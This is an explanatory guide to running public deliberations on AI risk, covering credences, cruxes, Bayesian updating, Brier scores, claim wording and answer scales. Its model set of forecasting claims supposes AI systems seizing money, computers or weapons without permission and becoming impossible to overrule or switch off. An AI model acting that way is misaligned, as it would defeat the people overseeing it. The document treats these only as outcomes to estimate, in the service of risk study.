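# How to structure a public deliberation on AI risk so that participants state their credences and say what evidence would change them

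## Credences, cruxes and the two practices behind this kind of deliberation

A public deliberation is an organised discussion in which people learn about an issue and reason about it together before giving their views. Universities and technology companies have already convened members of the public to deliberate on artificial intelligence (AI). When the subject is the risks AI may pose, a convener can also ask participants to state as a number how probable they think a claim is and to say what evidence would change that number. Ordinary debates leave out both requests.

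Participants state their credences because words can hide disagreement. Two people can both call AI "a serious risk" while one means a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other means 60%. If they go on to argue about regulating AI companies, neither will know that their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 60. Since neither has said what would change their mind, each can only guess which arguments are worth making.

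Professionals have made the same mistake. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes a 1951 US intelligence estimate, which he had helped to produce, that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, which jolted the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers ("probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points), but others at the agency resisted. One objected that such definitions give language a precision it doesn't have. The objection has some merit, since a person who says 60% can rarely explain why it isn't 55%. But the board members were up to 60 points apart, and the wording they agreed on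 hid this.

Vagueness also protects the speaker. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, told a June 2026 conference session that high-status experts have little incentive to give numbers, because a wrong number can damage their standing (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). The habit is common in discussions of AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, observed that people in policy debates and congressional hearings assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever say what belief they are starting from. When researchers do ask, the answers differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project, AI experts put the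 chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

### Credences, cruxes and updating

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. One way to give the number a meaning is through betting. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 60% should find it acceptable to pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the same idea to show why credences have to fit together. A person who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its opposite would pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second, $105 in all, and collect $100 whatever happens. (The link to betting is loose, as the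 encyclopedia also notes: a person who hates to gamble may refuse a good bet on something they firmly believe.)

An everyday dispute shows how the other terms work. LessWrong's *Double Crux*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning, imagines two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake, because one thinks there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't. Call them Anna and Ben, and give them some invented numbers. Anna's credence that crocodiles live in the lake is 5% and Ben's is 80%. Both would put the chance that the lake is dangerous at 90% if it has crocodiles and at 10% if it has none. These last two figures are conditional credences: the probability a person would give to a claim on the supposition that something else is true. In symbols, if U is the claim that the lake is dangerous and c is the presence of crocodiles, they are P(U|c) and P(U|not c). Each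 person's overall credence follows from them:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

For Anna this comes to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. For Ben it comes to 74%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the lake has crocodiles | 5% | 80% |
| Credence that the lake is dangerous | 14% | 74% |
| The same, after a full survey finds no crocodiles | 10% | 10% |
| The same, after an angler reports seeing one | 38% | 88% |

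A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the main claim. Whether there are crocodiles is a crux for both Anna and Ben, and a survey that ruled them out would end their disagreement. Changing a credence in response to evidence is called updating. The standard rule for updating, which philosophers call conditionalization, has two steps. Suppose Ben divides 100 points of belief into 72 on "crocodiles and dangerous", 8 on "crocodiles and safe", 2 on "no crocodiles and dangerous" and 18 on "no crocodiles and safe". If the survey rules out crocodiles, he first reduces the first two to zero. He then scales up the other two in proportion until they add to 100, which makes them 10 and 90.

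Evidence is usually weaker than that. Suppose an angler reports a crocodile, and Anna and Ben agree that such a report is ten times as likely if the lake has crocodiles as if it has none. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds on crocodiles by ten. Anna goes from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34%, and Ben from 80:20 to 800:20, or about 98%. Their credences that the lake is dangerous rise to 38% and 88%. They interpreted the same evidence in the same way and made no error, but they are still 50 points apart on the danger because they started from different priors (their credences before seeing the evidence). Philosophers disagree about whether coherent priors can be wrong. Subjective Bayesians say they can't, while objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias. A convener doesn't have to settle this, but should not take disagreement that outlasts a good discussion as proof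 that somebody reasoned badly.

A third swimmer, Carla, fears the cold water and thinks the lake is 70% likely to be dangerous with or without crocodiles. Crocodiles are not a crux for her, so an afternoon spent discussing them would not change her estimate. Pablo, who created an entry on cruxes for the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often raise an objection but would still reject the view if somebody answered it in full. Conditional credences can reveal this. If Carla had named crocodiles as her worry and then given 70% both ways, the group would know to look for another reason.

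The same arithmetic applies to AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's credence was 2% assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and 10% assuming rapid progress. The speed of progress is therefore probably a crux for many of these experts.

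### What forecasting supplies

Methods for eliciting and using such numbers come mostly from forecasting, the practice of making probabilistic predictions and checking them against events. Forecasting depends on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide on a set date whether a claim came true. The institute's 2026 survey shows why the wording has to be exact. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count under the written rule because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would call it a yes.

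Once a claim resolves, forecasters can score the credence. The usual measure for a yes-or-no claim is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the credence they actually hold. Someone who believes 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%, compared with 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

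Good scores require both calibration and resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes calibration as a match, across many questions, between the probabilities a person assigns and how often the events occur. For example, about seven in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Resolution, which here is unrelated to resolution criteria, means giving high credences to events that happen and low credences to events that don't. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every morning is calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

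Forecasters also question the same people repeatedly, as the institute does through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its survey is part of. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this may help to separate real updating from noise.

Forecasting studies usually leave out the public. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to study which questions would most inform people about AI risk. Its 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagreed about AI risk, had 22 participants, all of them generalist forecasters or domain experts. LEAP is a survey that does include the public, and its results suggest that the omission matters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.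 The median superforecaster gave 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. But LEAP doesn't bring these groups together to find out why they disagree.

### What deliberation supplies

The best-studied form of deliberative practice is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and develop questions, which they put to competing experts and political leaders. They then answer the original survey again. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

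Deliberation can change people's opinions. In America in One Room, a US event that Stanford News covered, participants rated 49 policy proposals. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of them and ended the weekend closer together on 22 of those. The opinions of a control group of 844 voters who stayed at home barely changed, which is good evidence that the event, and not the news of the day, caused the shift.

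But the answers are nearly always levels of support, and organisers tend to record agreement even when a question is about a fact or a prediction. At a 2011 poll in South Korea, the share of participants who agreed that unification with the North would benefit their country rose from 48% to 73%. Those percentages don't show how confident each participant was. Someone 55% sure of the benefit and someone 95% sure would both be counted as agreeing, and a person who fell from 95% to 55% over the weekend would appear not to have changed their mind. Citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of residents works out recommendations, are further still from recording credences. The one described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) brought together 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland and produced 20 proposals. Deliberative polls on AI have mostly measured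 support too.

### What the convener is trying to achieve

Combining the two practices forces choices, and the right ones depend on what the event is for.

A convener who wants accurate credences should recruit people for their track record and knowledge, collect their credences privately and give more weight to the better forecasters. The claims also need to resolve soon enough to score. Nobody can check a credence about 2100 in time to learn from it, so the convener should ask near-term questions alongside the main claim.

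If the aim is mutual understanding, the convener should bring together people who disagree and spend most of the time on cruxes. *Double Crux*, an essay on the technique, gives the example of two people deadlocked over whether to spend more on space exploration, and advises them to set aside the verdict and ask what they would have to know about the universe to reach one. Participants can come to understand each other without their credences converging. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups barely moved towards each other, but Karger judged that they had largely come to understand each other's arguments. That is a decent result for mutual understanding, though a disappointing one for accuracy, since the two groups can't both be right.

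Democratic legitimacy depends mostly on people who did not take part. The OECD stresses that policy makers, stakeholders and the wider public must have confidence in the process. That calls for a random sample, balanced briefings, published methods and an outside evaluation. It also means counting every participant equally, which rules out giving some participants' answers more weight to improve accuracy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a worldwide consultation through AI companies' chatbots and concedes that input from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy.

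Landemore's proposed questions are about what people want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do, not how likely any outcome is. Some would defend that choice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and that this doesn't normally require them to diagnose technical incidents. That is a fair reason not to treat a random sample's average credence as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to ask for credences at all. People who must decide how much risk to bear will have some figure in mind for how much there is, and a participant who would accept a 1% risk but not a 60% risk can't give a useful answer until that figure is stated.

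Whichever aim comes first, the steps follow roughly the same order. The organisers write claims that people can judge and choose the scale for the answers. Participants give their first credences in private, then see how the group's answers compare. Each participant names the evidence that would change their credence and says by how much, and the organisers rank that evidence by how much it matters. The group discusses the cruxes near the top of the ranking, and everyone states a credence again. Months or years later, when some of the evidence has arrived, the organisers ask participants whether they have updated as they said they would.

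## Writing claims about AI risk that people can judge

In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published two estimates of how badly AI might turn out. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46%, in a list of experts' figures that follows a sentence about extinction. It warns that definitions of "doom" vary, but a reader who skims the list will think that Christiano gives extinction a 46% chance, which is more than twice his estimate that most humans die.

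Participants in a deliberation can have the same problem. If the organisers ask them for "the risk from AI", each person has to guess what to estimate, so people with the same beliefs may give different numbers.

### The parts of a claim

A usable claim has an outcome, a threshold that settles whether the outcome has happened, a date and a causal role for AI. It should also make clear what participants should assume about policy. Researchers have made these choices differently. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts and superforecasters about a collapse of the human population to below 5,000. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers three versions of an extinction question, which are listed in its *FAQ*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a lecture audience at Harvard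 one of those versions, with an added assumption.

| Wording | Outcome and threshold | Date | Role of AI | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Population below 5,000 | Before 2100 | A proximate cause | None |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or a million years with under 1 million people or under $1 trillion of yearly output | Starting before 2100 | The cause | None |
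| AI Impacts, general version | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | AI advances cause it | None |
| AI Impacts, control version | The same | None | Human inability to control AI causes it | None |
| AI Impacts, dated version | The same | Within 100 years | AI advances cause it | None |
| Kestin and Soares | The same | None | AI advances cause it | Companies proceed "largely unimpeded" |

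Extinction and disempowerment are better as separate claims. AI Impacts combined them to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, but acknowledges that it therefore can't tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. When 59 people who work on existential risk answered a similar question in February 2026, one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. People also disagree about what disempowerment is. Another respondent wouldn't use the term if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with present-day humans gone. A third wondered how much control most people already have over their time.

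A threshold of 5,000 survivors avoids these arguments, but it excludes even a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity, which would leave about 80 million people alive. The adversarial collaboration tried to include collapses short of extinction, but its criterion would take a million years to check. A convener who wants to cover such disasters can add a claim about a less severe outcome, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

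The date in a claim can matter as much as the outcome. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were about 20 points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years, and added large falls in population or well-being to the list of outcomes. On this question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because the organisers changed both the date and the outcomes, we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap. But the two groups were much closer on whether AI is dangerous than their answers about 2100 suggested.

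AI's causal role is the part of a claim that organisers most easily leave vague. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. That counts under AI Impacts' general version. It probably doesn't count under the control version, because the AI did what its users wanted, and people could disagree about whether AI was a "proximate" (direct) cause. Organisers should decide a few such cases in advance and print them under the claim, because they can't rely on participants to notice the difference. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version, even though every catastrophe that fits the control version also fits the general one, so the control version can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves.

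### Credences under an assumption

Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Anyone who does so gives a conditional credence, which can be far from their overall credence. Suppose a participant thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if companies are left alone and 10% if governments step in, and thinks there is a 40% chance that companies are left alone. Her overall credence is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. A newspaper that reported her as giving "a 50% chance of catastrophe" would nearly double her overall credence.

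The median answer at Harvard before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave without the assumption. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that adding the assumption may have raised estimates. Their audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the assumption.

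Some people object to being told what to assume. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' survey. Some of its questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, and he thought this framing promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. His objection is fair if the organisers never ask how likely the assumption is. If they do ask, sceptics can answer the conditional question and still record their doubt about the assumption.

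Conditional questions are also necessary when a group will later discuss regulation, because it needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. A convener can first ask for an overall credence, "taking into account everything you expect governments and companies to do", and then for a credence under each policy. Wherever the organisers publish a credence, they should state the assumption next to it.

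### Probability, belief, priority and policy

Events on AI risk often mix up four kinds of statement. One is the probability claim, such as "AI will cause human extinction before 2100", and the right response is a number. Another is the belief statement, such as "AI systems could escape human control", which people agree or disagree with. Belief statements, like the nine in Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, can show how people think about a subject. But people with very different credences can agree that something "could" happen, just as they can agree that it is "a serious risk".

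A person's response to a statement about priority is a poor guide to their credence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a sentence that called reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked people who rejected the sentence to explain why. The most common reason, which 36% mentioned, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. A convener who took disagreement as a sign of low credence would misjudge many of these people. Agreement isn't much more informative. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of respondents agreed with the sentence, though 43% of them put the risk below 40%.

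Policy preferences don't follow from credences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts and policy support separately. Economists and the general public had the same median forecast for annual US economic growth up to 2030 (2.5%). But economists mostly supported retraining workers (72%) and opposed a government job guarantee (14% support), while the public supported both. Different credences can also lead to the same policy preference. One sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response, because either risk would be far too high.

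An event can include all four kinds of question, but the organisers should put them in separate parts of the questionnaire and never convert one kind into another.

### How a share of votes became a probability

Professional forecasters can make this kind of mistake too. In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these predicted shares of panellists as probabilities, writing that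 the average expert saw a 23% "chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

The institute sensibly asked panellists to predict the panel's votes, which anyone can count, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and then nobody could score a direct forecast. But an expected share of votes is not a credence, and panellists with different credences can give the same answer. Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should expect a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%. A colleague gives rapid progress a 30% chance. He also expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, but nobody to choose it otherwise. He should also answer 27%, though he thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as she does.

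Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections, including that the Forecasting Research Institute had dropped the words "best matching". A panellist who expected almost no progress would have had to choose the slow scenario, even though household robots can already unload a dishwasher in that scenario. The institute agreed to restore the qualifier. A report author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's verdict is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. By 2 December, however, the institute had corrected the full report and its announcement. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

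The description has been corrected, but we still can't tell what the experts meant. With the scenario descriptions, the question was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% average probably mixes expected shares with credences, in unknown proportions.

Later surveys asked for probabilities. In the study of economic effects, which used similar scenarios, AI experts gave rapid progress a 16% chance on average and economists gave it 14%. The respondents were different people, so the misreading may not explain why these figures are lower than 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is a probability, but it is still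 about panellists' agreement rather than about whether artificial general intelligence will exist. A convener who wants to know what participants believe should ask them directly, and add a question about a future panel only if the answers need scoring.

### Splitting a claim into premises

A claim such as "AI will cause human extinction before 2100" combines several questions, and people who disagree about it may agree on most of them. The 2023 adversarial collaboration identified four that divided its participants: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. A convener can turn these into premises and ask participants for their credence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying a participant's answers gives their credence that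 all the premises are true. Here are two invented participants.

| Premise, supposing that those above it are true | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds human abilities well before 2100 | 80% | 70% |
| Some of these systems have goals that would lead to human extinction | 40% | 40% |
| They could kill everyone if nobody stopped them | 50% | 10% |
| Society fails to stop them, and humanity dies out before 2100 | 50% | 20% |
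| **All four** | **8%** | **0.56%** |

Dana's result is 14 times Emil's, but they agree on goals and hardly differ on timing, so they should talk about what an advanced AI could do and who would stop it. In a real study, Karger and colleagues asked separately how fast AI will progress and how that would affect the economy, and found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects.

Critics object that long chains bias the result downward. People are reluctant to write 98%, so they write 90%, which over ten premises lowers the product from 82% to 35%. They also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. Dana wrote 50% for the chance that society would fail to stop a dangerous AI, because if AI systems already have lethal goals and the means to act on them, society has probably missed some warnings. Without that assumption, she might have written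 25%, and her result would have been 4%. The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a person using AI to kill everyone on purpose. Forecasters sometimes call this set of errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

Defenders reply that the multiplication itself is exact:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C)

The errors in a chain of premises come from how people fill it in, and a single overall guess has errors of its own. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, which may be why AI Impacts' control version got the higher number. This defense of chains is convincing for about four premises but not for ten, because small errors in each step add up and few participants can keep nine suppositions in mind.

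Participants should give an overall credence before they see the premises, and compare it afterwards with the product of the probabilities they give the premises. If Dana first said 20% and her chain gives 8%, she may have been thinking of other routes to extinction, set a premise too low or guessed too high at the start. She can then change either number. It also helps to build the opposite chain, from the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If that gives her 40%, the two results add up to 48% rather than 100%, and she needs to work out where the other 52% belongs.

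### A model set of claims

The following claims would suit an event in early 2027. Several adapt wording from McCaslin and colleagues or from LEAP. Participants give an overall credence in each claim except the last, which is conditional on a stated assumption.

1. By 31 December 2027, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, will report a system that completes software tasks with 80% reliability at four times the length of the longest it had reported by the day of the event. (The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it.)
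2. Between the event and 31 December 2027, the US, the UK or the EU will block the release of an AI system, or order its withdrawal, on safety grounds.
3. Between the event and 31 December 2028, an accident or attack with an AI system as a direct cause will kill at least 50 people. Military operations don't count.
4. By 31 December 2030, an AI system will take control of money, computers or weapons without its developer's permission, and the damage and the cost of stopping it will exceed $5 million.
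5. By 31 December 2035, a commercially available AI system will outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
6. Before 2100, AI systems that no group of people can overrule or switch off will control most of the world's economy and armed forces.
7. Before 2100, the human population will fall below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause.
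8. Before 2100, the human population will fall below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause, supposing that no government tightens its rules on AI development after the day of the event.

The METR claim has a relative threshold because fixed ones go out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a system had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The policy claim covers withdrawals as well as first releases to make cases like the US government's June 2026 action against Anthropic's models easier to judge.

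Some claims will still need a ruling, for example on whether an AI system was a direct cause of an accident. The organisers should name three judges in advance and publish how claims will be handled if a source such as METR stops reporting.

Organizers should test the wording on people outside the field. AI Impacts has test respondents explain aloud, as they take its survey, what they think each question means and how they reach an answer. Half a dozen volunteers are enough to find the worst problems, and a claim needs rewriting if two of them explain it differently.

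## Choosing the scale on which people answer

Participants who read a claim the same way can still give very different answers, depending on the answer format the organisers choose. Suppose three participants judge the claim that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Farah thinks the chance is one in a million, Goran 2% and Hilde 30%. Here is what each would probably record on seven common scales.

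| Scale | Farah | Goran | Hilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point agreement | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Disagree |
| Verbal terms | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ranges to tick (Harvard's seven) | Under 5% | Under 5% | 20–40% |
| Percentage box, whole numbers | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Slider, 10 cm long | 0 cm | 0.2 cm | 3 cm |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3.3 |
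| Log odds (base 10) | −6.0 | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Goran thinks extinction is 20,000 times as likely as Farah does, but their answers on the first three scales are identical.

### What each scale records

A five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" is quick to fill in, and organisers can compare the results with opinion polls that used the same statement. It works well for statements about priorities and policies. It works badly for probabilities, because participants must decide for themselves how likely something has to be before they agree with a statement about it. One respondent to a poll by AI Impacts complained that the poll didn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The respondent often said no because they had judged whether the risk was likely, but someone with the same credence who judged whether it was possible would have said yes.

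Verbal terms have the problem that Kent found among his colleagues, and there are also too few of them for low probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of language models, uses eleven terms from Mosteller and Youtz's pooled data on how people interpret such terms. They range from "impossible" and "very unlikely" through "even chance" to "almost certain" and "certain". The list has no "almost impossible" to match "almost certain", so Farah and Goran both have to choose "very unlikely".

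Words can still help people find their place on a numerical scale. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that researchers designed for medical specialists. They put verbal terms close to the numbers on a single line and added "(almost)" to the words at both ends to mark very small and very large probabilities.

Ranges suit a large audience with phones, but they hide some changes in credence. Someone who goes from 41% to 59% stays in the same Harvard range, and Kestin and Soares note that moving one range can mean a change of 5 points near the ends or 20 in the middle. Participants with no firm view may also take the options as a guide to which answers are normal, and answer low if fourteen options are below 10% and only two are above 90%. AI Impacts found in one of its polls that buttons lowered people's answers.

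A percentage box records the credence itself, which organisers can average, score and use in calculations. It does need a short explanation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean before asking for any numbers. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) concludes from experiments with weather forecasts that ordinary people can understand probabilities and make better decisions with them, but people have years of experience with rain and none with extinction. Very small credences are also hard to enter. If Farah thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million, a box that accepts only whole numbers forces her to write 0%, as if she thought extinction was impossible. If the box accepts decimals, she has to work out that one in a million is 0.0001%.

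A slider from 0 to 100% is pleasant to use, but on a 10 cm line everything below 1% falls within the first millimetre. The handle's starting point may also influence the answer, so organisers should hide the handle until the participant touches the line.

A "1 in X" scale lets Farah state as small a probability as she needs. But it is clumsy for likely events, since 90% becomes "1 in 1.1", and some people will forget that a bigger X means a smaller chance.

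A log-odds scale has room at both ends to distinguish credences close to 0% or 100%. The position of a credence p on the scale is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). In base 10, 50% is at 0, 1% is at about −2 and 99% is at about +2. Participants don't need to see any logarithms. The organisers can print a line with 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99% and so on marked at their log-odds positions, and ask people to put a cross on it. *Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018) cites research suggesting that people generally represent numbers logarithmically, so this scale may also suit the way they think.

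On a log-odds scale, the same evidence moves everyone the same distance. The angler's report of a crocodile raised Anna's credence in crocodiles from 5% to 34% and Ben's from 80% to 98%. Anna's credence rose by more percentage points, but both people moved one full step in log odds because they multiplied their odds by ten.

The choice of scale can also decide whether a group seems to have converged. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log odds, from 1.10 to 0.91. Someone weighing the cost of a policy should look at percentage points, because expected deaths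 rise in proportion to the probability. Log odds are better for judging how differently two people read the evidence, but they can exaggerate trivial differences. A move from one in ten million to one in a million counts as much as a move from 1% to 9%, though few people have any reason to choose one of those two tiny probabilities over the other.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

People who write 50% may think the event is as likely as not, or they may have no idea. Answers of the second kind can distort a group's result. Suppose fifteen people give a 2% chance of extinction and five write 50% because they don't know. The average is 14%, seven times the estimate given by everyone who had an opinion. The median is still 2%, which is one reason to prefer it to the average.

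Ignorance is a poor reason for writing 50%. A participant who knows nothing about extinction could use the same reasoning to give 50% each to AI, a pandemic and nuclear war as the cause. Those add up to 150%, but humanity can die out only once, so the total can't exceed 100%.

Organisers should offer a separate "I don't know" button and explain that 50% means equally likely to happen or not. They can then ask anyone who still answers 50%: "Do you think the two outcomes are equally likely, or are you unsure what to answer?" People who are unsure should have a chance to give a rough figure, because if they are left out, the answers will come mainly from people who already had a view.

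### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament shows how much the way a question is asked can affect people's answers. The sample was 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, a co-author of one of the institute's reports on the tournament. When the institute first asked them for percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts', which were 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause.

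In a follow-up survey, the institute gave the same group ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%. Taken literally, it means that AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random newborn is to become US president.

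One possible explanation is that the examples taught people how small a probability can be, since Karger suggests that people often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Another is that the examples suggested what to answer. When the institute removed the lowest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. The format could matter too, because people usually see percentages in election forecasts and "one in a million" in talk about lotteries.

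These explanations are hard to separate because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The same people also answered both times, so they had already thought about the question before giving their second answer. A better test would randomly assign new participants to four groups.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 2% | Not tested |
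| **"1 in X"** | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

The two groups given examples would see them in the format they answer in, so the percentage group would see the chance of death by lightning as 0.0003%. If both of these groups gave tiny answers and the other two stayed near 2%, the examples would explain the drop. If only the two "1 in X" groups gave tiny answers, the format would explain it. If only the group with both the examples and the "1 in X" format gave tiny answers, the drop would depend on the combination. A fifth group could see examples that go no lower than 1 in 100, to test whether people base their answers on the lowest example.

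By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups may well be less affected, since many experts already have a settled view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But an effect far smaller than the one in the public survey would still matter. For example, a 100-fold reduction would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%.

### What later research has found

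In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, Morris (2023) says the institute had begun testing new ways to elicit very small probabilities. One idea was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Morris also says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight once asked about it. No format removes this difficulty, so the 2% may be partly a product of the question.

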